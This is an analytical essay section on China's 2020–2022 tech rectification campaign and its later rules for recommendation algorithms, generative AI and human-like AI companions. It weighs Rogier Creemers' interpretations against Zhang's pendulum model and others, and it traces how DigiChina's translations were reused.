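The authorities acted against the largest internet companies before the detailed rules were in place. In late October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Shortly afterwards, the authorities stopped the share offering of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, 48 hours before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest in the world. In July 2021, the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it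 listed in New York. Investigations and new rules then spread to most kinds of consumer platform.

Creemers (2023) argued in *The Great Rectification* that the campaign of 2020 to 2022 had six policy goals. Foreign commentators usually called it a "tech crackdown", and many instead attributed it to Xi's wish to humble Ma.

| Goal | Example |
|---|---|
| Managing macroeconomic risk | Banking regulators took charge of online lending |
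| Maintaining content control | New rules for the algorithms that recommend content |
| Addressing social concerns | Limits on overwork and better protection for delivery drivers |
| Remedying market imbalances | An 18 billion yuan fine on Alibaba under competition law |
| Mitigating foreign risks | Security reviews before foreign listings by firms with data on a million or more people |
| Supporting technology development | Pressure on platforms to invest in areas such as chips and AI |

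He explained his choice of the word "rectification" in an essay for The Wire China and in a DigiChina (2023) forum. Robotics, biotechnology and business software were barely affected, and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intense year. Tencent and Didi suffered although they had nothing to do with Ma. Much of the campaign also applied existing law to companies that had escaped it. The ban on working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, came from ordinary labour law, and many of the "new" rules for online finance already applied to banks.

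He also thought the documents had given plenty of warning. Work on both data laws began in 2018, the year China passed an e-commerce law, and in 2019 the State Council published an agenda for the platform economy that contained many of the later measures. Anyone who claimed not to have seen it coming, he wrote, "wasn't looking". That judgment is too harsh, because he was writing after the event, when it is easy to pick out the plans that mattered. He granted that the intensity might have been hard to foresee, and even an investor who had read the 2019 agenda closely would not have known to sell before November 2020.

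Content control explains the campaign less well than the other five goals. A fellow of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in the same forum that censorship followed its own political logic and that analysts should separate it from the regulation of new technology. Creemers accepted that regulators would have made their content rules anyway, so those rules explain little about the campaign's timing.

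### Zhang's pendulum

Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, starts from the timing of the campaign and describes a cycle with four players. China's top leaders are powerful generalists who depend on specialised regulators for information. While the leaders favour growth, the regulators avoid upsetting them, the companies lobby for lenient treatment, and censorship muffles public complaints. Problems therefore build up unseen until they threaten stability. The leaders then intervene, and every agency rushes to show its zeal. The agencies are likely to go too far because the courts do little to restrain them.

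The abruptness of the Ant and Didi cases supports Zhang's account, and so does some of Creemers' own evidence. In his Wire China essay, he compared the market regulator's fine against Alibaba, for which the regulator published a detailed legal argument, with the CAC's 8 billion yuan fine against Didi for breaches of data law. The CAC cited misconduct going back to 2015, six years before the law it seemed to be applying was published. Zhang's model predicts this kind of excess, but the contrast also supports Creemers' point that the campaign involved separate agencies with their own habits and ambitions. Creemers and Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, wrote a chapter on the CAC in *The Emergence of China's Smart State* (2023), which Creemers edited with Straton Papagianneas and Knight.

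Later events support both Zhang and Creemers. By January 2023, Didi was accepting new customers again after 18 months, and a senior banking official said work on the platforms' financial businesses was "basically completed". Zhang had expected such swings to continue. But the rules outlasted the campaign, as Creemers had stressed. Ant had to accept much tighter financial supervision, and Ma's share of its voting rights was due to fall from over 50% to about 6%.

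For the most part, Creemers explains what the regulators wanted, while Zhang explains why they moved so late and then so hard. Zhang says China is exceptional in how it regulates its technology companies rather than in its reasons for doing so. They disagree about the years of leniency before 2020. Zhang attributes much of the delay to leaders' lack of information, whereas Creemers said in the 2021 interview that the leadership had knowingly let the platforms grow, for fear of killing "the chicken with the golden eggs". The State Council's 2019 agenda supports Creemers's account, because by then the central government had already documented many of the problems. Poor information can hardly explain the final year of delay. Lobbying and the desire for growth, which are also part of Zhang's model, explain it better.

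## Rules for algorithms and generative AI, and who uses the translations, 2017–2026

In July 2017, four years before the Chinese government regulated recommendation algorithms, the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published a full English translation within two weeks, one of the new project's first major translations, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*.

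The State Council also set a timetable for regulation, with rules in some areas by 2020 and initial AI laws and security assessments by 2025. It told a leadership group on science reform to promote the legislation, and an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan. But the CAC eventually led the drafting of the main rules. A reader who followed Creemers' advice to note which bodies receive which tasks would therefore have expected the wrong regulator, although the plan's timetable was roughly accurate.

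The four translators also wrote an analysis, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). In his part, Creemers argued that the plan was more like a Santa's list than a moonshot, which has one clear goal. He found little in it on how to reach its goals apart from spending money, and thought officials had included some phrases only to soothe rival agencies. He still expected real resources to follow, many of them for domestic problems such as healthcare costs. Triolo and Webster thought the science ministry was trying to stay relevant, and doubted that planners would lead a field in which private companies had the data and the talent. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, gave more weight to defence and to competition with the United States.

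### Why the Party expects AI to help

Creemers explained the optimism behind the plan in "The Ideology Behind China's AI Strategy", his chapter in Ding, Chun and colleagues' *The AI Powered State* (2020), a collection from the British innovation foundation Nesta. He started from the Party's claim to have the correct doctrine, as he had in *Cyber-Leninism*. After Mao's death, thinkers such as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen applied the theory of complex systems to society. According to the essay, they held that society, like nature, follows objective laws (*guilü*), which a government can learn and use to engineer progress.

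Until recently the Party lacked the information and computing power to act on this idea. It now hopes that sensors will provide more reliable information than local officials do, and that shared databases will replace incompatible files. Creemers likened this to Silicon Valley "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that the right code can fix any social problem. He expected the approach to work where people agree on the goal, as in much of healthcare, and to backfire where values conflict. Software that made decisions autonomously would also threaten the Party's monopoly on political decisions.

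His two accounts of the 2017 plan don't fit together well. In 2017 he found little in it about how to reach the goals. In 2020 he was struck by "the level of detail and intricacy" of the path to them, and took this as a sign of systems engineering. But his original explanation, that a committee gave every agency something, would also account for a long plan that covers everything. The 2020 essay is more convincing about what the Party hopes for. In a single paragraph, the State Council promised better schools and hospitals and technology that would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" to keep society stable.

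### The algorithm provisions

The CAC issued draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021, and Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) published their translation the same day. Helen Toner was then director of strategy at CSET. Creemers alone revised the translation for DigiChina's English version of the final text, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022). The provisions apply to services such as news feeds, search results, online shops and the apps that dispatch delivery drivers.

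| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, in force March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The CAC | The CAC coordinates; the telecoms ministry, the police and the market regulator share the work |
| Mainstream values | Providers must promote them, especially on front pages and hot-search lists | Same |
| Switching off | Users can turn off personalised recommendations | Same, but the provisions now include a fine for companies that don't comply |
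| User tags | Users can choose, revise or delete them; no discriminatory tags | Users can choose or delete them; no explicit ban on discriminatory tags |
| Workers | Dispatch apps must safeguard workers' rights | Same, with pay, rest and holidays named |
| Maximum fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Some clauses serve both users and the Party. Article 14 forbids companies to rig hot-search lists, which protects users from paid or faked trends. Article 11 requires the same companies to manually fill those lists with content that fits "mainstream value orientations", so they must still manipulate what people see, but for the Party's purposes.

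The right to switch off recommendations is similarly limited. It frees users from a company's profile of them, but the front page they then see is still subject to Article 11. Toner also doubted that many people would use this right on a service like Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where the recommendations are most of the appeal. Deleting tags would not help much either, because Douyin relies heavily on what people watch and for how long.

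Algorithm filing is more focused on political control. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or can mobilise people. An app that dispatches couriers has to respect their right to rest, but it doesn't have to file unless it also meets one of these criteria. Providers that must file have ten working days from launch to tell the CAC what type of algorithm they use and where, and to submit a self-assessment. The CAC must accept a complete file within 30 working days, so formally this is registration rather than licensing.

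The consumer protections do have substance, however. The CAC's draft set no fine of its own for violating the switch-off right, but the four regulators added one in the final text. They also removed the duty to promote mainstream content on front pages from the list of offences fined under the provisions, but the duty still applies through China's many other laws and rules on content. The addition of the market regulator probably explains a new article against monopolistic uses of algorithms, as Webster suggested, although the draft had already banned "self-preferencing" and improper competition.

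Two translation errors affect how English readers see this balance. In English, Article 12 appears to recommend "content de-weighting", which sounds like demoting unwelcome posts. The Chinese term, *neirong quchong*, means removing duplicates, a mild remedy for repetitive feeds. In the article on workers, the draft's Chinese text covers how apps allocate orders and how they reward and penalise workers. The English has "sign-on" instead of "orders" and omits the penalties. Both errors remain in Creemers' revision.

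Creemers predicted in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the draft's very low maximum fine would rise, and it soon did. He also noted that the rules did not address algorithms used by government bodies, so people gained rights against companies but no strong ones against the state. This refines his 2017 forecast to Digital Asia Hub that the Chinese debate on algorithms would probably not be about individual rights. The final provisions have a chapter on users' rights.

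He saw the draft as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how companies rank content, rather than only deleting content and producing propaganda. In The Wire China in 2023, he called the controls on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content "merely the latest in a long series of rules" on online information. The two statements are compatible because the rules applied a long-standing aim to new technology. But this continuity explains Articles 6 and 11 much better than the clauses on couriers or unfair pricing, which he had traced to public concern about workers and consumers. He also noted that it was unclear how the authorities would oversee the algorithms that companies registered.

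### What the CAC softened for generative AI

Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023. Three months later, after ChatGPT had prompted a rush of Chinese competitors, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), a team of four that included Creemers, translated the draft. The translators are listed in random order, and they consulted China Law Translate's version during editing. Seven government bodies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in July.

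| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and public use | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
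| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it; no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Political content | Output must reflect the "Socialist Core Values" | Providers and users must uphold them |

Large models need so much text that no developer could have fully met the original duty on training data. Toner had warned that Chinese companies would struggle to assemble enough data under it. The regulators relaxed most of the duties that would have slowed developers down, but they kept the limits on political content and added a ban on harming the nation's image.

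Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to feedback during the public consultation. The whole process took about three months. They also note that the measures are new in treating providers of generative AI as producers of the content their models generate. Earlier rules separated content producers from the platforms that carried their content, and platforms were generally liable only if they knew or should have known about an infringement.

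This qualifies the view Creemers gave in April 2023 in DigiChina's forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* He found the draft unsurprising because the CAC had issued "very similar sets of regulations" for all kinds of online content since 2014. He was right that the lists of banned content and the reliance on large companies to police it followed earlier rules. But holding a company responsible as the producer of what its chatbot writes goes further than requiring it to police its users.

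In the same forum, Creemers expected Chinese services to become narrower and more practical than Western ones, built into products such as cars and household appliances. He observed that people don't usually ask an appliance for relationship advice. But by 2026 Chinese regulators were writing rules for AI companions that users had become emotionally attached to, so he underestimated at least that part of the market. In an undated interview with Kalavinka Advisors, *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, he described "a bit of a hype cycle with generative AI" and expected much of the "doomsaying" to prove unfounded.

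Creemers discussed official thinking about risk in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a commentary with Arcesati for CSIS, a Washington think tank. He drew on four translated texts, including a white paper from a government research institute and an article by two academics on ChatGPT and national security. He concluded that risk management was "a first priority", particularly where content or national security risks might threaten the regime, and that businesses would have to carry much of the burden. AI was also essential to Beijing's plan to upgrade its industries, which would bring more competition with the West.

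Zou and Zhang see a different balance, with the final measures emphasising development more than the draft did. The changes suggest that the priority depended on the risk. Officials accepted less certainty about accuracy for the sake of growth, but made no similar concession on political content. Creemers also saw companies as having obligations to the government. In March 2025 he told Times Higher Education that a Chinese company is "expected to support the government in the realisation of its development goals", as quoted in Universiteit Leiden's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education* (2025).

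### Problem-solving, bargaining or ideology

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, explains the same rules without referring to Party ideology. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, she argues that regulators step in when a particular use of AI starts to cause concern. Opaque recommendation systems led to the algorithm provisions, convincing fakes to the deep synthesis rules, and chatbots to the generative AI measures. Each set of rules builds on the last, and she sees the lack of a single AI law as an advantage because small rules can keep up with the technology.

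The timing supports her account, because in 2017 the State Council had planned for AI law in general, but nobody had planned a response to ChatGPT. Her account is weaker on who decides what counts as a problem. The news app Toutiao created a concrete problem, but mostly for the Party. According to a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, officials became concerned because the app's algorithm threatened the Party's ability to set a single narrative and choose which stories people saw.

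In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and later work, Matt Sheehan, a fellow at Carnegie, describes how scholars, journalists, technologists and companies shape the rules alongside government agencies. Zou and Zhang quote his description of their roles as "a mix of public advocacy, intellectual debate, technical workshopping, and bureaucratic wrangling". This range of influences explains the softened duties of July 2023 better than ideology does. Sheehan also noted in the DigiChina forum that the deep synthesis rules already covered AI-written text, although their drafters had been thinking of deepfakes. The CAC could respond quickly to chatbots because it could reuse the filing system it had built for recommendation algorithms.

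Creemers' approach is best at explaining what stays the same through all this bargaining, and the technical standards are a good place to look for it. Companies rely on these standards to learn what the broadly worded measures mean in practice. According to a December 2025 CSET survey, a technical document from February 2024 lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaked personal data, would appear on most countries' lists. But the drafters also included guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, which can be explained without any consumer complaints.

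CSET concludes that the related draft standard of May 2024 is mainly about preventing output the Party finds objectionable. That is true but a little loaded, because CSET's examples include criticism of one-party rule, bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, and many democratic governments also object to most of these. CSET also found it unclear how far companies racing to release models would follow the standards.

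Creemers told Kalavinka Advisors that the policy and regulatory texts he works from were easy to obtain. But by December 2025, CSET had found no public full text of two standards on training data that China had finalised in April. If more rules move into standards like these, Creemers' method will miss more of them because it depends on published documents.

The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, are the best support for Zhang's argument. According to Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, providers must detect signs of dependency or dangerous emotions in users, have a human step in during emergencies, and offer a mode for minors. Some large platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the requirements. Loneliness and emotional dependence are social problems in any country, and politics alone would not have produced these requirements.

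The algorithm provisions had already banned systems that lead users into addiction. In April 2023 the CAC wanted chatbot providers to prevent excessive reliance among all users, but in July it limited this to minors. Three years later, the new rules covered all users again, and more strictly. This fits both Zhang's idea of learning by stages and Creemers' 2021 description of the Party as paternalistic about the morality of online services. The new rules also require content monitoring, in keeping with the regulators' usual concern with what people read.

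### Where the translations went

Other institutions have reused DigiChina's translations. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the translated 2017 plan in Creemers, Webster and colleagues' *In Their Own Words*, naming all four translators. George Washington University's DataGovHub based its summary, *China AI Strategy*, on the same translation but credited only New America. The Australian National University's repository holds the draft algorithm provisions and lists DigiChina as the author of the English draft on generative AI.

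AGORA, a CSET-linked database of AI policy documents, has an entry for the Chinese central government's draft measures (2023) that matches DigiChina's translation word for word, including the translators' bracketed notes, but doesn't name the translators. People who use the database may therefore rely on Creemers' work without knowing it. These cases show that researchers and officials had access to the texts, but not what anyone concluded from them.

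For the final generative AI measures, both AGORA and the Australian repository use a translation by China Law Translate, Jeremy Daum's site. Digital Policy Alert's *China* provides another. China Law Translate's version errs on one sensitive point, confusing state power with sovereignty, as DigiChina's translation of the Cybersecurity Law also does. DigiChina's translation of the April draft of the measures gets this right.

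The translators now do somewhat different work. DigiChina has translated drafts and plans quickly, and adds comments from several specialists. China Law Translate concentrates on legal texts, and CSET has taken on the technical standards, which now contain much of the detail. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publishes English reports on Chinese research and policy on the risks of advanced models, a subject the rules Creemers translated cover only briefly.

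DigiChina's influence is also larger than his own. Only the revised algorithm provisions are credited to him alone, and he started from a joint draft. According to the DigiChina newsletter, the project later covered an expert proposal for an AI law in 2023, and China's AI safety institute and a message from Xi to the Politburo in 2025. Triolo, Toner and Johanna Costigan are named as contributors to the coverage of Xi's message.

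AI governance researchers more often credit or use the work of people other than Creemers. Jeffrey Ding thanked Kania and Toner for their comments in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), an early report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, though this doesn't prove that he used the translation. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded an audio version of Sheehan's 2023 paper for its students, explaining that they would probably know less about how policy is made in China than elsewhere. Creemers also named Sheehan when Kalavinka Advisors asked him whom to read on AI.
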